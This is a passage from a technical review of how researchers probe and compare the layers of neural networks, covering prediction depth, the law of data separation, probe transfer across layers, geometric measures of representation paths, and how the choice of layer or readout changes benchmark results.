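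Part of their point follows from how averages work. Suppose a network resolves half the cases of one task at layer 2 and the other half at layer 10, and every case of another task at layer 6. Both tasks have an expected layer of 6. Two tasks with expected layers of 5 and 7 may also have gains that overlap at almost every layer. A difference between expected layers is evidence about the order of the tasks, but showing that they occur in separate stages would require gains that hardly overlap.

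*Echoes of BERT* (2025) re-examined the question with 25 models, from the original BERT to Qwen2.5-7B, and reported that grammar still tends to become readable before meaning and discourse. This is compatible with the criticism, since an average order can recur across models even if their layers don't divide the work cleanly. The expected layer is uninformative for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural, because linear probes could read it throughout the models. When scores are that flat across layers, the total gain is close to zero and noise determines the expected layer. For example, cumulative scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.91 put the expected layer at 5, while 0.90, 0.91, 0.91, 0.91 and 0.91 put it at 2.

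### Removing what the input already reveals

Probe scores can also fall from one layer to the next for a reason that has little to do with the property under study. Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second on parts of speech because it made individual words easier to identify. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this in *Conditional probing* (2021) by giving the probe the word's identity directly.

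They fit two probes. One reads the baseline B, which is the context-free vector of the word, joined to the representation h(l) of the layer under study. The other reads B joined to a vector of zeros. The score of the layer is the difference:

Perf([B; h(l)]) − Perf([B; 0])

Researchers had long subtracted the score of a probe on the baseline B alone from that of a probe on h(l) alone. This is misleading when B and h(l) hold different parts of the answer. Suppose the word by itself gives the right part of speech 95% of the time, a layer that encodes only what is needed for the ambiguous words scores 40% alone, and the two together score 99%. The older subtraction gives −55 points, as if the layer made predictions worse. Conditional probing gives +4 points, which is what the layer adds.

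If performance means the negative cross-entropy loss, the difference estimates a conditional version of usable information, H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, h(l)), in bits. Hewitt and colleagues report these values for ELMo:

| Property | Older subtraction, layer 1 | Older subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
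| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the correction shrinks the first layer's lead from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Word identity therefore explains about half of the lead, but the first layer still holds slightly more usable contextual information, whereas selectivity had put the second layer clearly ahead. In RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT, ordinary probe scores for parts of speech decline in later layers, but the part-of-speech information that can't be inferred from the word alone stays readable much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the correction makes no difference.

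This affects the choice between one layer and many, because a single "best layer for parts of speech" mixes two quantities that vary differently with depth. A user who already has the words should use the conditional profile, while one who has only the stored vector should use the ordinary profile.

### Prediction depth, or when an answer stops changing

All of these profiles average over examples. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, instead computed a depth for each image. At a series of layers, they compared the image's representation with those of the training images, took the 30 nearest, and let them vote on its class. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote agrees with the network's final answer:

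depth(x) = min { l : c(m, x) = ŷ(x) for every m ≥ l }

Here c(m, x) is the class that wins the vote after layer m, and ŷ(x) is the network's answer. If the votes after layers 0 to 5 are cat, dog, dog, cat, dog, dog, and the network answers "dog", the prediction depth is 4. Prediction depth doesn't depend on the correct class, so even unlabelled and misclassified images have one. Unlike a mean over layers, it depends on the order of the layers.

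Baldock and colleagues measured the depth at which a network's prediction for an image settles, using two convolutional networks and a plain feedforward one on four sets of small images. The average depth was lowest for Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, and highest for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of objects. Images whose predictions settled only at the very end tended to be mislabelled or confusing to look at.

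The main experiment trained 250 networks, each on a different random 90% of a dataset, and examined the images each network had not seen. When an image had a low average depth, nearly all the networks gave it the same class, whether or not that class was correct. As depth rose, the minimum agreement fell linearly. In another test, an image's depth in one network predicted how much 24 other networks would agree about it. Low-depth predictions were also more often correct, and the networks had learned them sooner during training.

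Two networks might have the same probe accuracy at the last layer but reach their answers at very different depths, and prediction depth would reveal the difference. Prediction depth also undermines the idea that one layer is best for a whole dataset, since the prediction is settled almost at the input for some images and only at the output for others. For one kind of difficult image, Baldock and colleagues greatly improved accuracy by predicting from a middle layer rather than from the network's output.

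However, the definition is strict. If 19 of 20 votes are "dog" and the second-to-last is "cat", the prediction depth is the last layer, the same as for an image whose votes were "cat" at every layer before the last. The ranking of images by prediction depth also depends partly on the network. Rankings agreed better between the two convolutional architectures than between a convolutional network and the feedforward one.

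### The law of data separation

If some layers did most of the work of telling classes apart, there would be good reason to study those layers first. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found that in many image classifiers, all layers contribute about equally. They measure how badly the classes are separated with

D = Tr(SS_w · SS_b⁺)

SS_w is the matrix of variances and covariances within classes, SS_b is the same for the class averages, and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse, used here in place of division. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. With one coordinate and two equally common classes centred at −1 and +1, the variance between classes is 1, so D equals the variance within classes. A low D means tight, well-separated classes. Computing D requires labels but no fitted classifier.

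Write D(l) for the value on the training data after l layers. The law is

D(l) ≈ ρ^l · D(0)

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the network and the data. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, ρ was 0.818, so each layer removed about 18% of the remaining D and it took about three and a half layers to halve it. In nine networks of 4, 8 or 20 layers, the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.000.

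Since D keeps falling, the last hidden layer is the best one for the classes the network was trained on, which agrees with Alain and Bengio's probes. But it is best only because it comes after all the others. The step that leads to it is no larger than any other, and He and Su conclude that explanations of a prediction have to consider all layers together. A hospital choosing a vector could accept the law and still use only the last layer.

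The equality also holds only on a logarithmic scale. In the 20-layer network, the first layer removes 18% of the original D, while the step to the last hidden layer removes only about 0.5% of it because so little is left. The expected layer is 10, halfway through the hidden layers, if the gains in the expected-layer formula are reductions in log D, but about 5 if they are reductions in D itself. Probe accuracy follows a different scale again and may level off long before D stops falling.

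He and Su give a theoretical argument for preferring equal steps. The network's total reduction of D is the product of the ratios D(l)/D(l−1). Suppose an error in the weights adds a small ε to each ratio. The total then changes by about ε times the product of the ratios times the sum of their reciprocals. For a given product, that sum is smallest when the ratios are equal. If two layers together cut D to a quarter, ratios of 0.5 and 0.5 give a change of 1.0ε, while 0.25 and 1 give 1.25ε. The argument assumes that ε is the same for every layer, which He and Su acknowledge is doubtful.

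He and Su also compared two networks with about the same training loss and accuracy. The one that followed the law reached 23.9% accuracy on test data, while the other, in which they had frozen part of the training, did not follow it and reached 19.7%. If this held widely, the shape of the profile would help predict test performance when training results could not. But this is one pair of poor classifiers, and they also found networks that perform well without obeying the law.

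The law has other limits. It appears only late in training, after the network has begun to fit its training examples almost perfectly. It disappears without batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the numbers inside a network during training. In ResNets, it holds for blocks of two or three layers but not for single layers. It does not seem to hold for BERT, perhaps because language models build features of tokens rather than of sentences. The disagreement about which layer to use is strongest for language models, where the law does little to settle it.

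Later theory partly supports this. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, separation improves by at least a constant factor per layer in networks without any nonlinearity. The proof measures separation by Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them. This measure differs from He and Su's D, so the result does not contradict their statement that linear transformations leave D roughly unchanged.

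Suppose two classes have their centres at (−1, 0) and (+1, 0), with variances within each class of 0.1 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and a linear layer shrinks the second coordinate to a tenth of its size. The ratio of total within-class variance to total between-class variance falls from 1.1 to 0.11, a tenfold improvement. He and Su's D remains at 0.1 because the second coordinate doesn't help distinguish the classes, and the best linear probe is exactly as accurate as before. So a network can follow the total-variance version of the law even if the classes are equally decodable at every layer.

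In the model from the *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, the amounts of noise and nonlinearity determine whether all layers improve the separation equally, or whether the shallow or the deep layers improve it more. Uneven progress also appears in practice. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) compared the similarity of representations within a class to the similarity between classes in six tabular foundation models. These are transformers that receive a table with labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. The difference generally grew with depth, but in LimiX-2M it was already large in the early layers, and in TabPFN(v2) it jumped at layer 5. Their measure is not D, so this doesn't refute the law, but it gives no reason to expect equal steps in these models.

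### Testing one layer's probe on another

Two layers can have the same probe accuracy and still store the property differently. For example, layer 1 might encode a label in its first coordinate and layer 2 in its second. A probe fitted at either layer would be perfect there, so the profile of accuracy across layers would be flat, but the layer 1 probe would fail on layer 2. To find such cases, researchers fit a probe at each layer and test it unchanged on every layer. The scores form a matrix whose diagonal is the ordinary layer profile. The test makes most sense in networks with a residual stream, where a given coordinate can keep its meaning from layer to layer.

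In the tabular models, Rezaei Balef and colleagues found that probes worked better on layers after the one they were fitted on than on layers before it. They conclude that later layers keep earlier features and add new ones. A probe fitted on an early layer would then work on later layers because the features it relies on are still there, while a probe fitted on a late layer may rely on features that earlier layers do not have yet.

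The same reasoning applies to the model's final decoder, the part that turns the last representation into a prediction. When the researchers applied it directly to earlier layers, its predictions improved in sudden jumps at particular depths. But separate decoders trained for each layer already made good predictions from early layers. Someone who tried only the final decoder would have concluded that the early layers contained much less information than they do.

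Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found a much sharper pattern in an eight-layer transformer trained on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. They fitted 243 probes at each layer, one for every combination of a digit and a row, column or box, to predict whether the digit already appeared there. Probes from layers 1 to 3 failed on every later layer, but probes from layers 4 to 7 were almost perfect throughout the middle of the network. When the researchers altered the directions these probes found to make a digit seem already placed, the model's score for the correct move fell most at layer 4.

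For monitoring this property, the choice among layers 4 to 7 hardly matters, and a single probe could serve all four. A best-layer score alone would not show this. The early probes failed to transfer because the property was not yet linearly readable in the Sudoku model's early layers, so there was little for them to learn that would work in later layers. This is consistent with the tabular results, since the tabular models already had useful features in their early layers.

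Kniazev and Fijalkow describe the change at layer 4 as a phase transition and say that the board representation is absent before it. Their scoring probably exaggerates the contrast, because it counts a digit as correct only if the answers for all 27 rows, columns and boxes are right. If errors were independent, probes that were each right 95% of the time would score 25%, and probes that were right 99% of the time would score 76%. A steady improvement from layer to layer could therefore look sudden.

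A probe can also appear to transfer badly only because its threshold is wrong. When Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the probes to later steps of the same solutions, exact accuracy fell towards zero as the grid filled up. The AUROC of the middle-layer probes stayed at 1.0, so they still ranked the cases perfectly and only their thresholds were wrong. That test moved probes between steps rather than between layers, but a shift in the average representation from one layer to the next could lower accuracy in the same misleading way. A transfer matrix is easier to interpret if it reports AUROC alongside accuracy.

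## The case for measuring how representations change between layers

Layer profiles and transfer tests use every layer, but they rely on probes, which need labels. If nobody thinks to label sarcasm, no probe will show where a model detects it. Pandey and colleagues therefore start from the shape of the path that representations take through the layers, instead of from labelled properties of separate layers. They call this "discovery-oriented rather than confirmatory". They borrowed the approach from neuroscience, where researchers track the joint activity of many neurons as a path over time and have found that the path's curvature varies with the complexity of a task.

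Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, also worry that a probe on one layer may rely on the wording of the prompt. A displacement leaves out whatever the layer did not change. For example, a coordinate that encodes a word's identity and has the value 50 both before and after a layer adds nothing to the displacement, however much it affects a probe on either state. Displacements only partly solve the problem, because a layer's update can also depend on the wording.

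### Four measures of change

Path length adds up the sizes of all the displacements:

length = Σ ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖, summed over l from 0 to L−1

Here ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length of a vector. The turning angle compares the directions of successive displacements. With v(l) = h(l) − h(l−1),

turning angle at layer l = arccos( v(l) · v(l+1) / (‖v(l)‖ ‖v(l+1)‖) )

The angle is 0° if the path continues straight on and 180° if it doubles back. Pandey and colleagues average it over the layers and call the result curvature. Cosine similarity between neighbouring layers has almost the same formula, but it uses the states themselves:

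similarity = h(l) · h(l+1) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+1)‖)

It equals 1 when both states point the same way from the origin, whatever their sizes.

These measures follow one input at a time, whereas centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two layers over a whole set of inputs. Stack the representations of n inputs at one layer as the rows of a matrix X, subtract the average of each column, and compute K = XXᵀ. This is an n-by-n table whose entries show how alike each pair of inputs is at that layer. If K′ is the same table for another layer, then

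CKA = Σ K_ij K′_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ K′_ij²)

and arccos(CKA) is a distance between the layers, from 0° to 90°. Rotating a layer's vectors or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it, and the two layers can have different widths. The arccos is necessary for measuring paths. If researchers used 1 − CKA instead, two successive steps of 30° in the same direction would add up to 0.27, while the direct route of 60° would measure 0.50, so a stop on the way would make the journey shorter.

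Unlike path length, CKA distinguishes the two possible layers in the XOR example. Over the four inputs, adding the product x₁x₂ as a third coordinate moves the representation by 35°, while adding a constant 1 moves it by 0°, because CKA subtracts each coordinate's average, which removes the constant. But a layer can change how similar the inputs are to one another without changing what a linear probe can read. Copying x₁ into the third coordinate does this, and it moves the representation by 18°.

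### The scale problem

The simplest argument for looking at the path a representation takes through the layers is that different paths can end at the same point. Suppose path A goes from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and then to (3, 4), while path B goes from (0, 0) to (1.5, 2) and then to (3, 4). A probe on the last layer cannot distinguish them, but path A has length 7 and turns 90°, while path B has length 5 and is straight.

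Now suppose the network multiplies every input's last state by 10. A linear probe on that layer can divide its weights by 10 and produce exactly the same scores, provided its training doesn't penalise large weights. The length of path A, however, rises from 7 to about 51. The table shows what happens to several measures, including the curvature formula that Manson (2025), in *Curved Inference*, applies to language models:

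κ = √(‖a‖²‖v‖² − (a·v)²) / ‖v‖³

Here v is half the difference between the next state and the previous one, and a is the difference between the two displacements.

| Measure | Path A | Path B | A, all states doubled | A, last state × 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path length | 7 | 5 | 14 | 51.3 |
| Length ÷ straight-line distance | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.03 |
| Turning angle | 90° | 0° | 90° | 56° |
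| Cosine similarity, last two states | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Manson's formula, ordinary distances | 0.77 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.008 |

Dividing by the straight-line distance from start to end solves the problem only when every state grows by the same factor. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) uses this ratio, and *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar correction. When the state at only one layer grows, the long step to it outweighs the others, and a path with a right-angled detour looks almost direct. The turning angle also changes. Of the measures in the table, only the cosine similarity stays the same when the last state grows.

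Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found that hidden states in Pythia, a family of language models, change size a lot at the first and last layers and little in between. Raw path length would give those layers disproportionate weight. Most language models also rescale the hidden state before using it, so its size affects the network's computation less than it affects the path length. Liu and colleagues therefore measure angles between states.

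Manson replaces ordinary distance with one based on the model's output, so that a displacement counts as large if it would greatly change the scores of possible next words. This discounts changes that have little effect on the output, but Manson's curvature still depends on scale, decreasing as scale increases, whereas path length increases. Manson reports correlations of −0.56 and −0.89 between curvature and step size. Calculating curvature involves dividing by the cube of the speed, which would tend to produce a negative correlation by itself, so these figures are weak evidence that representations turn more sharply when they move in small steps.

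### Roundabout paths

Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, treated each layer as a point in a space of representations, where one can measure distances and angles and find the shortest route between two points. This let them test the natural guess that each layer brings the representation closer to the desired output. They first tried this in 2022 on residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The trained networks took roundabout paths under several distance measures, so the finding is unlikely to be an artefact of one definition of distance.

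A network whose representations take a direct path through the layers and one whose representations take a roundabout path can have equally good final layers, so a probe score would not reveal which path a network takes. But a roundabout path may serve no purpose. In Euclidean space, twelve steps of length 1, each perpendicular to all the others, cover a distance of 12 but end only √12, or about 3.5, from the start. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so layers that make unrelated updates will produce a similar path.

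Liu and colleagues found signs of such a pattern in Pythia, where successive updates to a token were only weakly correlated and had large angles between them. To interpret this, they trained small residual networks to imitate a 128-layer one. When the larger network's layers had independent random weights, the small networks also made small, even updates that were almost perpendicular to each other. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers in a language model probably do similar jobs and reduce error by averaging. If so, much of the path's length comes from errors that partly cancel, and its bends don't necessarily mark distinct stages of a computation.

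### Do paths bend more for reasoning?

Pandey and colleagues made the most direct attempt to link the shape of the path to what a language model is doing. They used GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and wrote 150 prompts in five families of 30. For each prompt they averaged the token vectors at every layer and measured the path of the average. These are the mean turning angles in radians (one radian is about 57°):

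| Prompt family | Example | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical variation | "a small cat" | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Single concepts | "eagle" | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Ambiguous words | "The bat flew at night" | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Analogies | "hot is to cold as fast is to" | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Multi-step reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins" | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

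The representations of reasoning prompts turn by 41° to 48° per layer on average, and those of lexical variations by 15° to 18°. The standard deviations within families are about 3° to 7°, so the two groups hardly overlap. The sharpest turns come at 20% to 45% of the network's depth. Ranking the families by path length gives the same order, except for the ambiguous words. Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature could indicate how complex a task is without labels, and might one day be used to flag difficult inputs as they arrive. They present this as a hypothesis and stress that their results are correlations.

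They report three other patterns. Prompts about animals, vehicles or emotions cluster by category in the later layers. The two meanings of a word such as "bank" start close together, begin to separate at 20% to 25% of the network's depth, and are about five times as far apart by the end. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers is 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the network, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half, and 0.60 to 0.70 at the end.

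This work still relies partly on labels. Computing a turning angle requires none, but Pandey and colleagues could link large angles to reasoning only because they had already sorted the prompts into families. The clustering score uses category labels directly. It is also computed separately for each layer, so it belongs with the layer profiles and does not measure change between layers.

In a control with random-weight networks, the differences in turning angle between families shrank to less than 0.05 radians. This is good evidence that the differences depend on training and do not follow from the architecture and prompts alone.

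The other control, shuffling the order of the layers, is much less informative. Pandey and colleagues state in their abstract that all four effects vanish when they shuffle the layers, but they give no shuffled figure for the turning angle. It would be roughly 120° for any family of prompts. When a path visits a fixed set of points in random order, the average dot product of two successive displacements is exactly minus half the average squared step, so the cosine of a typical turn is around −0.5. Shuffling would therefore erase most differences in turning angle between families, whatever had caused them. For the clustering score, shuffling only rearranges the layers on the plot.

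Some of the numbers also need checking. Pandey and colleagues report a 5.6-fold separation for GPT-2 in their text, but the caption of their figure on ambiguous words gives 6.5-fold and describes it as coming from "mock data". The turning angles are also hard to reconcile with the cosine similarities. The angles between neighbouring states, measured from the origin, can add up to at most 180° plus the sum of the path's turning angles. GPT-2's path has eleven turns that average 0.56 radians over the five families, so the limit is about 530°. The twelve similarities between its neighbouring layers correspond to a total of about 510° if all are at the top of their reported ranges, but nearly 590° if all are in the middle. Both sets of results can be right only if most of the similarities are near the top of their ranges.

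### Prompt length and vector size

The reasoning prompts are complete sentences, often several, while the lexical variations are phrases such as "the cat". Pandey and colleagues did not match the families for length, so differences in the number of tokens could explain part of the gap.

Researchers who study other kinds of path take this problem seriously. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), which follows hidden states over the turns of a conversation, warns that a longer path is "mechanically more curved". *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), which follows them over tokens, compares geometry with difficulty both before and after removing the effect of length. Longer texts add steps to those paths, but a path over depth has the same number of steps for every prompt, so length would have to affect turning in some other way. Turning also doesn't consistently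 increase with prompt length in the table, where single words turn more than short phrases.

Prompt length could matter in one way through averaging over tokens. Suppose every layer moves every token by 1 in a shared direction that stays the same from layer to layer, and by 3 in a random direction that differs for each token and layer. For a single token, the cosine between successive updates is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, an angle of 84°. In an average over nine tokens, the random parts largely cancel and their squared size falls from 9 to 1, so the cosine is about 0.5 and the angle 60°. In this example longer prompts have straighter paths, which would hide a gap like the one Pandey and colleagues found. If the shared direction changed between layers, averaging would make that change easier to see, and the paths of longer prompts might turn more, enlarging the gap.

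Averaging over tokens may also help explain why the turning angles of Pandey and colleagues are so much smaller than those Liu and colleagues measured for individual tokens. It can't be the full explanation, because a one-word prompt leaves little to average, yet its representation still turned by only about 30°. The two studies also used different models and texts, and the first token of a text is unusual. Liu and colleagues found that about 0.4% of tokens almost stop changing direction in the middle layers, and those they checked were the first tokens of documents. A first token makes up most or all of a one-word prompt but only a small part of the average for a long prompt. Comparing the families therefore also compares different mixtures of first and later tokens.

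Growth in vector size is another possible cause. A layer that only lengthens a vector moves it along its own direction, so a series of such layers produces a straight path. If the vectors for lexical variations grow more than those for reasoning prompts, their turning angles could be smaller for that reason alone. Pandey and colleagues rescale the states to length 1 for their clustering score, but their formula for the turning angle uses the original states. The random-weight control does not rule out this explanation, because an untrained network changes its states very little from layer to layer, with similarities above 0.92, and may not reproduce the growth in a trained one. A fairly easy test would be to measure the angles again for prompts with equal numbers of tokens, one token position at a time, and check how they vary with vector size.

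Manson's prompts are better matched. They come in 20 sets, each with a neutral sentence and four variants that add a moderate or strong, positive or negative concern. In one set, the advice to practise a delivery "repeatedly" becomes advice to practise it "nervously" or "desperately". In LLaMA3.2-3b, curvature and step size increased with the strength of the concern, while the difference between moderate and strong versions was less clear in Gemma3-1b. Manson also observes that the paths differ little until the word that changes. This is guaranteed when the sentences begin with the same words, because these models process text from left to right and a later token cannot affect earlier ones. The differences after that point are informative, but changing a word also changes the meaning, frequency and sometimes token count, not only the emotion.

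Path geometry can nevertheless reflect something that barely shows in the model's output. He and colleagues ran stories through a language model and found straighter paths at the ends of sentences, followed by larger updates. After they accounted for several measures of how demanding each word was to process, whether the word ended a sentence still helped to explain the geometry. It helped considerably less to explain surprisal, which is −log of the probability the model gave to the next word. This supports the idea that the shape of the path is meaningful, but it doesn't show that a probe would have missed anything, because one trained to detect sentence endings might find them too.

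### Whether the shape of the path predicts correct answers

If geometry can replace labels in practice, it should predict something people care about. Wang and colleagues tried to use it to predict whether a language model's answer was correct. They averaged the hidden states over the answer's tokens at each layer, then measured the size of each step between layers and the angle between neighbouring states. They divided each measure by its value between the first and last layers and combined the two. In the model they examined most closely, correct answers had relatively longer paths and smaller angles between states.

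They tested two versions of this score on seven models and four subject areas. The average AUROC was between 63% and 75%, depending on the version and the area, while the best of ten other label-free methods averaged 55% to 66%. The signal is real but modest, and sometimes fragile. For Qwen1.5-7B on mathematics, one version scored 77%, but the other, built from the same steps and angles, scored 38%, so it tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

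Damirchi and colleagues ran a broader test with less encouraging results. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, once for each possible answer. For each run, they computed speed (the size of a displacement), acceleration (the change in speed), jerk (the change in acceleration), path length and two kinds of curvature. They then looked for rules that would pick out the correct answer, such as preferring a higher or lower value. Because they used the correct answers to choose the rules, these measures should have looked better than they would in practice.

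Speed did best, and on some datasets it beat the model's own choice of answer, but no measure did so consistently. The results for Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent, with most measures above random guessing but well below the model's own accuracy. The paths in this test ran through all the layers for one token, then all the layers for the next, so they were not purely paths over depth. Damirchi and colleagues also tried paths over depth alone, using either the last token or the average over tokens, but both gave worse results.

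Comparing this test with the results of Pandey and colleagues requires care, because papers define curvature differently and "high curvature" can mean a sharp turn in one and a straight path in another. Pandey and colleagues use the turning angle, so a larger number means a sharper turn. Damirchi and colleagues define "directional curvature" as the cosine of that angle, so a larger number means a straighter path. On their formula, path A above, which has a right-angled turn, scores 0, and the straight path B scores 1. However, they describe higher values as more abrupt changes of direction, which is the reverse of what the formula gives. He and colleagues use a cosine distance, which increases with the sharpness of the turn but isn't an angle.

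The failure to predict correct answers is compatible with the claim that reasoning prompts produce sharper turns, because a model can turn sharply on a difficult question and still get it wrong. But it weakens the case for replacing a probe with a single number about the path. Damirchi and colleagues plausibly suggest that such numbers fail because they discard direction. Rotating path A by 90° makes it run from (0, 0) to (0, 3) to (−4, 3). Its length is still 7 and its turning angle still 90°, but a probe could easily distinguish its endpoint from the original one. If a network encodes correctness mainly in the direction of its updates, no combination of lengths and angles between successive updates can recover it. Damirchi and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the displacement vectors, which keeps the directions but requires labels again.

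## How much the choice of layer changes the verdict

Measuring the whole path through a network takes more work than probing one layer, and there would be little reason to do it if every sensible layer gave the same result. But if the best layer varies a lot between tasks and networks, a score from one layer depends on the choice of layer as well as on the network. The size of the drop in score at other layers also matters, because when many layers are about equally good, the best one can vary widely with almost no effect on the score.

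### Middle layers against the last layer

*Layer by Layer*, by Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), is the main recent challenge to using the last layer by default. They turned texts into vectors with every layer of several language models and scored the vectors on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token; BERT, which fills in hidden words; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. On nearly every task, some earlier layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

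Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, had already reported averages for three models, one of them a version of Llama 3 retrained to produce text vectors (LLM2Vec):

| Model | Last layer (%) | Best layer (%) | Tasks on which the last layer was not best (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM2Vec 8B | 64.7 | 66.8 | 100 |
| Pythia 410M | 49.8 | 53.3 | 96.6 |
| Mamba 130M | 46.9 | 50.9 | 100 |

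The last column is weaker evidence than it looks. Pythia 410M has 24 layers, so if all of them were equally good, the final layer would score highest by chance on only one task in 24, and another layer would win on the other 96%. The size of the gains is more informative. Chance inflates the gains too, but Acharya and colleagues found that it added at most about two points when they chose among twelve layers, so it probably explains only part of a gain of 3.5 or 4 points.

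The verdict may also depend on the kind of task. Only 10 of the 32 tasks in *Layer by Layer* involve fitting a classifier to the vectors. The others, such as grouping articles by topic or judging how similar two sentences are, compare the vectors directly. A classifier can give a useless coordinate a weight of zero, but a direct comparison counts every coordinate at its full size. So the last layer could do badly at grouping articles even though a linear probe would still find the topic in it.

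In their November 2026 study, Odonnat and colleagues tested nine newer language models on 24 tasks, all classification, in 31 languages. The first two columns of scores below come from the residual stream, and the third comes from the best location they found anywhere in the model.

| Model | Last layer (%) | 60% depth (%) | Best location (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | 56.1 | 58.1 |
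| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | 56.7 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | 55.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | 61.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | 59.3 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 61.7 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 62.6 | 64.3 |

Moving from the last layer to 60% depth added only about half a point on average and made one model worse, but it changed some rankings. Llama 3 1B beats Qwen3 1.7B by 1.1 points at the last layer but trails it by 0.6 at 60% depth. Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3 3B also swap places. The three best models keep their order in every column. The choice of layer can therefore reverse a comparison between networks that are about a point apart, but it usually doesn't reverse larger differences.

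### The location inside the layer

The best locations in the table involve choosing where within a layer to probe, which researchers rarely consider. In most current transformers, a layer first rescales the residual stream, applies attention and adds the result to the stream. It then rescales the stream again, widens each token's vector with a linear map, applies a nonlinear function, narrows the vector and adds that result too. Researchers normally probe the stream after this final addition. Odonnat and colleagues probed eight points within each layer, running more than 144,000 probe evaluations across language and vision models.

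In all but one of the language models, the best point was just after the second rescaling. A probe there at 60% depth beat the usual last-layer probe by 2.4 points on average. It captured 86% of the gain available from the best location, whereas the best layer of the residual stream captured only 39%. Odonnat and colleagues chose this point and depth after seeing the results for these nine models, so the rule still needs to be tested on other models.

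The second rescaling divides each token's vector by its size and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number, which creates hardly any new features. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from giving the classifier numbers on a more convenient scale, rather than from the layer's processing of the text.

Odonnat and colleagues also tested 15 vision models on 18 image datasets. The point just after the nonlinear function was best in 65% of the 270 combinations. Using this point in the last layer alone captured 42% of the available gain, more than the 32% from searching every layer of the residual stream. Searching every layer at this point captured 78%. For these models, researchers who compare only the outputs of whole layers miss most of the improvement.

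The vector after the nonlinear function is usually about four times as wide as the residual stream, but a smaller experiment suggests that the probe doesn't benefit merely from having more coordinates. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, probed a vision transformer with 86 million parameters. On photographs with speckle noise, the best accuracy was 59.95% before the widening, 59.90% after it and 63.35% after the nonlinear function. The widening is a linear map, so it gives a linear probe nothing that the probe could not compute itself. The nonlinear function can create new features that a linear probe can read, as multiplication does in the XOR example.

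### One network, two best layers

The best layer can also depend on how researchers combine the token vectors. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, surveyed 25 language models with 66 to 581 million parameters on 13 datasets. The best layer came early in the network in 61.1% of runs when they averaged over all tokens, but late in 66.8% of runs when they used CLS, a special token whose vector stands for the whole text.

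In a model like BERT, the CLS vector is the same for every text at the input, so a probe on it can only guess until attention has brought in information from other tokens. An average over tokens already reflects the text's words at the input, and those words alone are often enough to identify its topic. In sentence encoders, which learn to give related sentences similar vectors, the best layer is near the end for CLS or the last token, but early for the average.

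Averaging over tokens does not always favour early layers, though. Odonnat and colleagues also averaged, and the best layer in their larger language models was 50% to 70% of the way through the network. So a rule of thumb from one group of models may fail on another even when the readout is the same.

Batra and colleagues made 383 comparisons with encoders, which are models such as BERT that use the text on both sides of each word. The best layer beat the last by 3.0 points on average. Their results for other types of model give these averages:

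| Type of model | Comparisons | Lead of the best layer over the last (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encoders | 383 | 3.0 |
| Sentence encoders | 82 | 4.5 |
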